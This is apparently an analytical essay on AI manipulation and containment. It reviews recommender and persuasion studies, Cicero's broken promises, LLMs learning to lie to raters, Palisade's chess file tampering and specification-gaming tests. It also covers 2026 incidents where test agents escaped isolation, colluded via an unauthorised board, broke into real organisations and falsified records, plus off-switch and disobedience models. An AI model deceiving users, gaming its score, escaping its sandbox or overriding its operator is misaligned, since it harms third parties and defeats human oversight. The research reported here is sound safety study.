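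No experiment supports this argument, although it is plausible for the case it describes, persuading wary people of almost anything. Influencing someone who isn't on guard, or slightly changing the habits of a million people, might take much less ability. Examples of this weaker influence therefore can't refute *If Anyone Builds It*, but they can show that a system without a general mind can manipulate people in some ways.

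### Recommender systems

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a system with almost no information about people. It recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and its score depends on clicks. It stores only six numbers about a user: how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing a post from the opposing side makes users more likely to click posts from their own side.

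The system was trained with Q-learning, which finds by trial and error which action brings the most reward in each situation. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on these. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It learned the reverse for right-wing users. It couldn't polarise centrists, so it showed them what they already liked.

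A calculation with partly invented numbers shows why this strategy gets more clicks. Suppose a user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, and each right-wing post raises the click rate on left-wing posts by 5 percentage points, up to the simulation's limit of 75 per cent. Thirty left-wing posts get 12 clicks on average, while seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones get about 18.

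In the actual simulation, the advantage was smaller. A crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending posts at random for a third of the session and then recommending only posts from the most successful source. But when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, it consistently produced the polarising strategy.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes drift toward whatever they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes choose more predictably, which makes them easier to please. The paper compares a recommender trained to satisfy users immediately with one trained to maximise long-term engagement. It then trains a third version with a penalty for content that doesn't suit users' original tastes, or the tastes they would have developed had they seen random content.

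The table shows the engagement each recommender collected, and what the same content would have been worth to users with those other tastes.

| Recommender | Value by users' tastes at the time | Value by their original tastes | Value by tastes after random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

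The long-term recommender got the most engagement by changing users' tastes until they liked content that had no value to them at first. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The short-term recommender also changed users' tastes, though less, so limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't fully solve the problem.

The researchers designed both simulations so that recommendations would change people. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which a long-term system would act on its incentive, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their environment highly abstracted. The results show that a simple learning system can find and use a way to benefit from changing people if one exists, but not how often one exists on a real platform.

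Field evidence shows that content affects people, but it doesn't establish that any real system has learned to change its users in order to raise its score. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes to the content people saw affected their behaviour, moods, beliefs or preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans took their polarisation effect from research on social media users, and report that platforms such as Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning (training by reward) in their recommenders. Some real systems may therefore have an incentive to exploit content's effects on users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

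### Cicero and the players of Diplomacy

Meta's Cicero influenced people through conversation, but only within the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory. They negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and their agreements are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played anonymously in 40 online games, sent 5,277 messages and scored more than twice the human average.

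Before messaging another player, Cicero predicted everyone's moves from the board and the conversations so far. It chose its own move, then picked the move that was best for Cicero from those the other player was likely to make or would benefit from. A language model turned this pair of moves into a message, such as a request for help with an attack on Bulgaria. Meta describes the system as able to reason about players' motivations.

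Cicero couldn't have played well without a model of people. The researchers had also trained a program to play Diplomacy without conversation, using only games against itself. The same method had produced superhuman play in two-player versions, but the program did poorly against several humans because it had not learned what human allies expect. A developer who restricts a system to Diplomacy therefore can't leave people out of its domain.

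Bakhtin and colleagues tried to make Cicero honest by basing each message on the move it planned to make that turn. But Cicero revised its plan after every message it sent or received, so it could make a promise that matched its plan and later break it. Also, what it wrote about later turns came from a model that imitates human players, not from its own plan. Peter Park and colleagues argued in a 2024 survey of AI deception that Cicero deceived people, citing agreements it had broken and falsehoods it had told. The people Cicero played against had chosen a game in which everyone expects betrayal, so it is hard to tell how well the same methods would work on an unsuspecting colleague.

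Cicero had a narrow objective and a narrow set of actions, but broad training data. Its 2.7-billion-parameter language model learned from internet text and then from nearly 13 million messages in old games. That fits the supplement's claim that conversation requires a broad understanding of people and the world. But Cicero still won the cooperation of experienced players, though it was far from able to think everything people can.

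### Training on users' approval

Training a general language model on users' ratings can also reward it for manipulating people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used this kind of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

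Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool failed. Users tended to give it bad ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drug use, as they might to a therapist. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging the harmful habit, while the rest rewarded proper advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their habits, while treating everyone else appropriately.

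Targeting so few users is hard to notice. If 2 per cent of conversations are harmful, a tester who reads 50 at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) also showed no difference from the original model when so few users were gameable.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the problem. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

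All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the scenarios are unrealistic. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained on real people's ratings learned to mislead their evaluators about factual and coding questions.

The findings are relevant to operators who rate their own systems. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on most of them. A laboratory director who rates her system's weekly reports is easier to target, because the system has her messages and can learn what she personally approves of.

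### Model size and targeted training

If strong persuasion required general intelligence, more capable models should be much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) tested this on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The study measured persuasion as the difference between their final opinions and those of a control group.

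Larger models were more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which are thought to be the same size and differ in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. If the trend for size continued, a model would need about 160 times the computation to gain 3.5 points from size alone.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models directly for persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older of the two GPT-4o versions. Training a model to imitate the most successful conversations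 had no significant effect on its persuasiveness.

The experiment shows that a persuasive model can be small, but not that it can be narrow. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of general data, and a version of GPT-4o selected its replies, so it also depended on a much larger general model. None of the researchers tested a model trained only on text about a single subject, such as housing policy.

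Personalising the arguments with information such as a person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion made surprisingly little difference, adding 0.4 points on average. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which produced 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Some psychological techniques, including moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values), did worse than the plain instruction.

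This is a problem for designs that protect operators by removing the system's models of people. A system with no information about its reader could still persuade her by making many relevant claims, which might be false. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

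### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, with AI systems that included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes, but the AI systems still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap.

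In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from how much information it can supply. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. An operator who can't remove a system's persuasive skill could therefore limit how much and how fast it writes, although the limited AI was still as persuasive as champion debaters who had practised against it.

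These were all general models, so the results are compatible with the view that strong persuasion requires generality. The models also fell far short of being able to convince anyone of anything. Of the people who opposed a policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. Among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

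### Why operators may react differently

None of these people was trying to keep control of an AI system. The participants in the persuasion experiments were paid volunteers who had little to lose by changing their minds, and Cicero's opponents were playing a game. Hackenburg and colleagues name the persuasion of human auditors as a risk in their 2026 paper but don't test it.

An operator might be harder to influence than the participants were. They weren't told whether they were talking to an AI, while the laboratory's director knows that she is. Knowing this may not protect her much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. She may also be bound by a rule that two people must approve internet access, in which case the system could change her opinion and still not get access.

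In other ways she is more exposed than the participants in the persuasion experiments. She uses the same system for months and depends on it for information about her own experiments, whereas their conversations typically lasted 9 to 14 minutes. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen a change of opinion. The participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

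A more direct test would have staff enforce a safety rule while working with an AI system whose goal would be easier to reach if the rule were relaxed, then count how often the staff relaxed it. This resembles the informal games in which one player tries to talk another into releasing a confined AI, except that in those games a person plays the AI.

### What chess engines and protein predictors lack

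Researchers haven't reported similar influence from chess engines or protein-structure predictors, though they have had little reason to look for it. A chess engine can learn by playing against itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this training can in principle find a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, so the engine doesn't need to know how people think. Bakhtin and colleagues note that communication has no value in chess. People play better after learning from engines, but their improvement doesn't affect the engine's training score. A protein predictor's score depends on how closely its structures match measured ones, so scientists' opinions don't affect it.

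| System | What it learned about people | Whether people's reactions affected its score | Reported influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine trained against itself | Nothing | No | No manipulation |
| Protein-structure predictor | Nothing | No | No manipulation |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender | Six numbers per user | Yes, through clicks | Polarised simulated users |
| Cicero | How people write and play Diplomacy | Yes, through other players' moves | Won the cooperation of real players |
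| Williams and colleagues' chatbot | A great deal, from general text | Yes, through ratings | Deceived simulated users |

The systems that influenced people differed enormously in how much information they had about people, but in each case people's reactions affected the system's score. Incentive diagrams are meant to reveal this path, which mattered more in these cases than the system's breadth.

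The persuasion experiments are an exception because most of those models had no reward that depended on participants' opinions. They persuaded people because the researchers told them to. A general model can therefore manipulate people on request, even if it has no incentive to. A protein predictor can't follow such a request, and its operator can keep it from developing an incentive to manipulate people by choosing a score that their reactions don't affect.

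But a small change to the product could create that incentive. Suppose a company lets scientists rate each predicted structure and retrains the predictor on the ratings. The predictor also reports its confidence in each prediction, and busy scientists might give confident predictions better ratings. The predictor could then learn to overstate its confidence, even though it has only processed proteins and ratings.

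## When a general system is given a narrow task

A system with broad abilities may complete a narrow task by methods outside the task's domain that its operator never thought to forbid.

### Two ways to win at chess

Winning a game of chess is a narrow task. A chess engine receives a position and returns a move, usually chosen from a few dozen legal ones. If it is losing, it can only pick the least bad move. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay by Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) in the magazine Noema, describes this as competence in a closed world, where the goal is fixed in advance and every situation is a legal position.

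In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the same task to language models that could also work with the files on the computer running the game. The models faced Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, from a losing position. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the results. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, changed the game's files instead of losing in a substantial fraction of trials. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, tried this only after a hint that normal play would fail.

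Stockfish played far better chess than any of these models, but it could not change the files. Although both had the same task, the models were more general and had broader permissions.

Two papers criticize Palisade's design. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* points out that it forces a conflict between honesty and success, because a model that plays fairly from a losing position will almost certainly lose. The result is therefore little evidence of how often models interfere when fair play would work. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also objects that the study used a single toy setting.

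Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings to test for specification gaming, which they defined as actions that score well but that the developers or users didn't intend. In one setting, a model had to send each customer a link for rating its service. It could raise its average rating by leaving out the link when a customer was angry, so the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link with angry customers than with friendly ones. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. In a third, a model sorted a user's email and could tell the user to ignore a colleague's message recommending a better email assistant.

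Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The researchers also compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it that developers had trained further in reasoning. In every pair, the version with more reasoning training gamed the specification more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 43 per cent in settings without coding and 301 per cent, to about four times the original rate, in those with coding.

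Part of that increase comes from greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the models without reasoning training had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, which made cheating impossible. This supports the case for removing skills. Instructions were less reliable, since explicitly forbidding a particular exploit, or letting the model give up on the task, reduced gaming substantially but didn't eliminate it. The researchers deliberately made the exploits easy so that they could compare weaker and stronger models, and they acknowledge that the settings may miss more complicated cheating.

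### The circuit that worked as a radio

A system doesn't need general intelligence to leave its intended domain. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe a computer program that designed electronic circuits. It repeatedly generated many circuits, tested them, and kept and recombined the best. The aim was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, in this case at 25,000 cycles a second (25 kHz). The program had ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

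It tested each circuit on the real board and scored any circuit with a frequency above 60 Hz by the formula

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency over two thousandths of a second, and k a constant. The fraction f_min / f_max compares the lowest and highest frequencies measured, so it equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal. A steady signal at 20 kHz gets 20,000k from the second term, compared with 25,000k at the target frequency. Below 60 Hz a circuit scored only a.

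Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. But some high-scoring circuits produced no stable oscillation of their own. They used the metal tracks on the board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, then amplified them. These signals were steady enough over the short measurement to score well. The circuits were so sensitive that their output voltage rose when somebody's hand came close.

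The experimenters chose the 60 Hz limit to exclude hum from the British mains supply, which runs at 50 Hz. They hadn't considered radio signals, and the formula doesn't depend on where a signal comes from.

Other circuits relied on their surroundings in different ways. Some worked only while the oscilloscope used to measure them was plugged in, because it had become part of the circuit. Others stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

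The program needed only a score that radio signals could raise and circuits that were physically able to receive them. It had no knowledge of radio and no goal of getting around a restriction. Bird and Layzell argue that such a result would be practically impossible in a simulation, where the experimenter has to specify in advance how each part can respond to its environment. That limit applies to a chess engine that learns on a simulated board, but not to an enzyme system whose candidates are tested in a real instrument. The enzyme system could, for example, come to favour proteins that interfere with the instrument's light sensor and produce a high reading without breaking down any plastic.

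Such a failure could waste months of laboratory work, but the circuits could not extend the exploit beyond the board, and the experimenters discovered the problem by connecting an oscilloscope. A narrow system can still exploit a channel its designers overlooked, and its narrowness mainly limits the harm it can do through that channel.

### Three sets of tests in 2026

In 2026, much more capable systems strayed from their assigned tasks during tests of their hacking skills. In a typical test, an AI agent must break into a designated practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it succeeded.

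The largest incident took place at OpenAI in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents were meant to exploit a given piece of software while isolated from the internet and from one another. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The main model involved was an internal one that OpenAI hadn't planned to release.

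METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but they included over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

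The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. Many agents already had the right flag but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

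Fortune reported in July that the models may not have thought they were cheating, and quoted OpenAI's statement that they acted ["in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem"]. METR's later reading of the agents' written reasoning partly contradicts this. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they expected the results to be useful and were inclined to help other agents. A few refused. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, they reasoned about deceiving the scorer, not people.

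After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

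The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model eventually recognised that the system was real but didn't stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then concluded that the environment was simulated. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

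The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the third set of tests in late July. In 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge, it found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) reports that AISI tested seven models, deliberately gave them internet access, and turned off their developers' cybersecurity filters. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes.

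| Tests | Assignment | Outside the assignment | Count | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Exploit a given piece of software | Broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own infrastructure | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Blocked, but the agents got through |
| Anthropic | Retrieve a flag from a fictional target | Broke into three real organisations | 6 of 141,006 runs | Open by mistake |
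| AISI | Solve a cybersecurity challenge | Acted against real people and organisations | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Open on purpose |

AISI's rate of 8.2 per cent of runs and Anthropic's rate of about one run in 23,500 can't be compared as measures of the same tendency. AISI gave its agents internet access, while most of Anthropic's tests had none, so the rates depend heavily on how often a system had the opportunity.

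One of AISI's cases is the closest of these incidents to manipulation. Scientific American reports that the institute called a sequence of actions by Mythos 5 its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. That person was a stranger, so the case doesn't show how an agent would treat its operator, who knows more about it and can stop it. But nobody had given Mythos 5 a task about people, and it already had the language skills and understanding of people it needed from its general training.

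### Faulty systems or faulty tests

One interpretation of these incidents is that sufficiently capable systems go beyond narrow assignments. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such unsanctioned actions "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and, according to CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's findings (2026), considered it a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during one of the training runs for the main model, and that training had rewarded some of them. The model's training may therefore have made it more likely to go beyond its assignment.

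The other interpretation is that the people running the tests were mostly at fault. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were told to break into something and had false information about where they were. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports that AISI asked readers to interpret its findings with "caution and nuance". The tested versions of the models aren't commercially available.

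This explanation best fits Anthropic's incidents with Mythos 5 and the internal research model. Both acted for most of their runs on the belief that their targets were simulated, and correct instructions might have prevented the damage. The explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because it continued after recognising that its target was real. It fits OpenAI's agents least well, because they got past a barrier that OpenAI had tested, and they recognised that Hugging Face was outside their assignment.

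But OpenAI's choices also mattered. It had given the agents impossible tasks without the protections it uses in its public products. In OpenAI's later tests on the same evaluation, using the software and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce how often the model compromised computer systems by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier warning signs.

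A hundredfold reduction in a fault may not be enough for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents. If the fault appears in 5 per cent of 20,000 runs, the reduction cuts the number of cases from 1,000 to ten. Ten may still be too many, because in OpenAI's tests a single agent set up the main message board and hundreds of others joined it.

Archer and Suhendra explain the incidents differently, arguing that a truly general intelligence would notice when circumstances made its instructions absurd and would reconsider them. In their view, language models can't do this because they only continue a course of action that earlier text began. They therefore see the incidents as signs of the models' limited generality rather than of machines pursuing their own aims.

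Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to reconcile with this. Anthropic's research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on ethical grounds. Archer and Suhendra could reply that these models were also extending a familiar course of action, in which a responsible engineer declines, but then it is unclear what behaviour would count against their view.

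If they are right, making a system somewhat more general could make it more dangerous. A chess engine can't leave its assignment, and the fully general intelligence they describe would recognize when to question one. The systems in between can leave an assignment but can't reliably recognize when they should. An operator could avoid that middle range by using a system with no abilities outside the domain, whichever explanation of the incidents is correct.

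The incidents all took place in cybersecurity, where the assigned work requires many of the same skills as escaping. An agent assigned to work on an enzyme would have less reason to use those skills, and nobody would have told it to break into anything. The settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built suggest that it might still take shortcuts, such as inventing a missing measurement, but they are weak evidence that it would attack another organisation.

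### Limiting permissions instead

An operator who needs a general system can leave its abilities intact and restrict its permissions. The usual rule for this, which security engineers call least privilege, is to give a program or person only the access needed for their current work. The researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 also produced guidance on managing AI agents, which lists least privilege first among its ten principles.

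Under the guidance, an AI agent's access changes with the task. The enzyme laboratory might start its agent with a read-only copy of the protein database. When the agent needs a sample of DNA, a staff member approves one order, and the permission ends once the order has gone out. Some actions, such as creating new user accounts, could stay forbidden whatever the task. An agent that needs more access has to get explicit approval and can't rely on a broad permission granted at the start.

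The guidance also recommends running the agent in an isolated environment, with limits on both files and network connections. An agent can leak sensitive data only if it can both read the data and send it out, so either limit helps prevent leaks even if the other fails. Several governments and companies recommend least privilege for agents, but it isn't yet an enforceable requirement.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue more broadly for limiting the power of AI systems rather than their capability. Power here means what a system is in a position to change in the world. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they don't think this requires drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They describe a future in which AI is much more advanced, but people and organisations still hold most of the control and supervising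 AI makes up a growing share of human work.

Restricting a general model with permissions has practical advantages over building a narrow system. A company can apply permissions to a model it already uses, without retraining it or finding out which of its skills are dangerous. It can also set different limits for different jobs, so a hospital and an enzyme laboratory can use the same model. The model keeps the broad knowledge that makes it useful for unexpected problems.

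Restricting permissions works only if the system can't get past the barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so they don't design their approach for a system that can defeat every human safeguard. But OpenAI's agents weren't superintelligent, and they still got past a tested barrier by finding unknown flaws. Restricting permissions becomes less reliable as a system gets better at computer security, which is the same problem Carlsmith's contractor poses for his employer's rules.

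The operator also has to know which permissions the system really has. Anthropic believed its test machines had no internet connection, and neither it nor its partner noticed the mistake until the review. A written policy of least privilege wouldn't have helped unless somebody had also checked the connection.

Even a correct list of permissions has to include whatever the task requires. OpenAI's agents needed a shared service for installing software, and they also used it as a message board. AISI gave its agents internet access because of what it wanted to test. It could have restricted them to a list of approved addresses, but for a task such as searching the scientific literature, an operator may not be able to write that list in advance.

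Limits on abilities and limits on permissions fail for different reasons, so they are useful together. If the enzyme laboratory leaves an internet connection open by mistake, a general agent stuck on an impossible task could search other people's computers for answers, but a protein predictor couldn't. If a model meant to be narrow has kept some programming skill, blocking its internet access gives its developers a chance to find out before anyone else is affected.

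## How results depend on the operator's competence

If the limits on a system's abilities and permissions hold, the operator has the final say over what it does. This lets her stop the system's mistakes, but it also means the system can't stop hers. Suppose the enzyme laboratory's system ranks the best candidate first, but the director misreads a chart and orders the ninth. The system can't overrule her or warn her, so the laboratory gets the ninth candidate instead of the best one.

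The operator's judgement limits the results, however capable the system is. Operators can also make mistakes before any work begins, such as setting a spending cap too low or leaving open an internet connection they believe is closed. Researchers have modelled when it helps to give a person the final say, and have measured how well people judge the output of narrow systems, mostly in medicine.

### The off-switch game

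*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine that can disable its own off switch. The machine aims to do what is best for its operator but is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be positive or negative. It can act at once, bypassing her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

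Let π(U) be the chance that she lets an action of value U proceed. If the machine waits, the expected value is E[π(U)U], the average of π(U) × U over all the values U might have. If it doesn't wait, its best choice is to act when the expected value E[U] is positive and to switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring to her is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

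An operator who never makes mistakes allows every good action and blocks every bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with such an operator, Δ (the machine's incentive to defer to her) is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A machine with this uncertainty has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because it learns from her decision whether the action is worth taking.

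Real operators do make mistakes. Suppose the enzyme system proposes an expensive experiment that is worth +10 to the laboratory with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The director judges it correctly with probability p, whether it is good or bad. Running the experiment without asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the system asks, a good experiment goes ahead with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, so the expected value is

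0.6 × 10 × p − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − p) = 10p − 4.

The gain from deferring is therefore 10p − 6, which is positive only if p is greater than 0.6.

| Chance that the director judges correctly (p) | Value if the system defers | Value if it acts at once | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

When possible gains and losses are the same size, as they are here, deferring to the director improves results only if the director is right more often than the system's own best guess. The director therefore has to be more accurate when the system is better. If 95 per cent of the system's proposals are good, deferring to a director who is right 90 per cent of the time makes the results worse.

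Oversight is easier to justify when mistakes do more harm. Suppose 95 per cent of the experiments are worth +10, but each of the others is worth −100 because it damages the laboratory. Running them all without asking is worth 4.5 on average, while asking the director is worth 14.5p − 5, where p is the probability that the director decides correctly. Asking is therefore better even if the director is right only about 66 per cent of the time.

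Unlike the machine in the game, which chooses whether to defer, an enzyme predictor that can only print a list always defers, even to a director whose decisions make the results worse. In the first example, the laboratory therefore gets 10p − 4 for any value of p, and would do better to switch the system off if p is below 0.4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider an operator who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

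π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how unreliable she is. With β = 5, she lets an action worth +10 proceed 88 per cent of the time, but an action worth +1 only 55 per cent of the time, so she makes most of her mistakes about unimportant actions. With β = 25, she judges the experiment in the first example correctly just under 60 per cent of the time, and deferring no longer pays.

If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring to such an operator is

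Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ is how steeply her approval rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. Deferring pays when the machine is very uncertain and her decisions follow the real value closely. It doesn't pay when the machine is nearly certain and her decisions are close to random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool alone. What the car should do is clear, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the child an off switch would make the trip less safe.

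People sometimes make mistakes about important things too, such as whether an X-ray shows cancer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption that such mistakes are rare. It works out the machine's best choice for any beliefs the machine holds and any pattern of human error, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

### Systems that work out what the operator wants

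A system could make up for its operator's mistakes by working out what she wants and doing that instead of what she says. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared such a robot (meaning any autonomous system) with one that follows every order. The first robot estimates the operator's preferences from her orders so far and picks the action that best satisfies them, even if that means disobeying her latest order.

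A robot that always obeys does only as well as its operator's orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible preference-learning robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and better unless the operator always gives the best order. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

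These proofs assume that the robot has a correct model of its operator. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models were wrong about which features of an action the operator cared about. If a model left out features that mattered to her, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. If the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

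The director might, for example, order a slower enzyme because it works at room temperature. A system with no information about temperature would treat her order as a mistake and make the faster enzyme instead.

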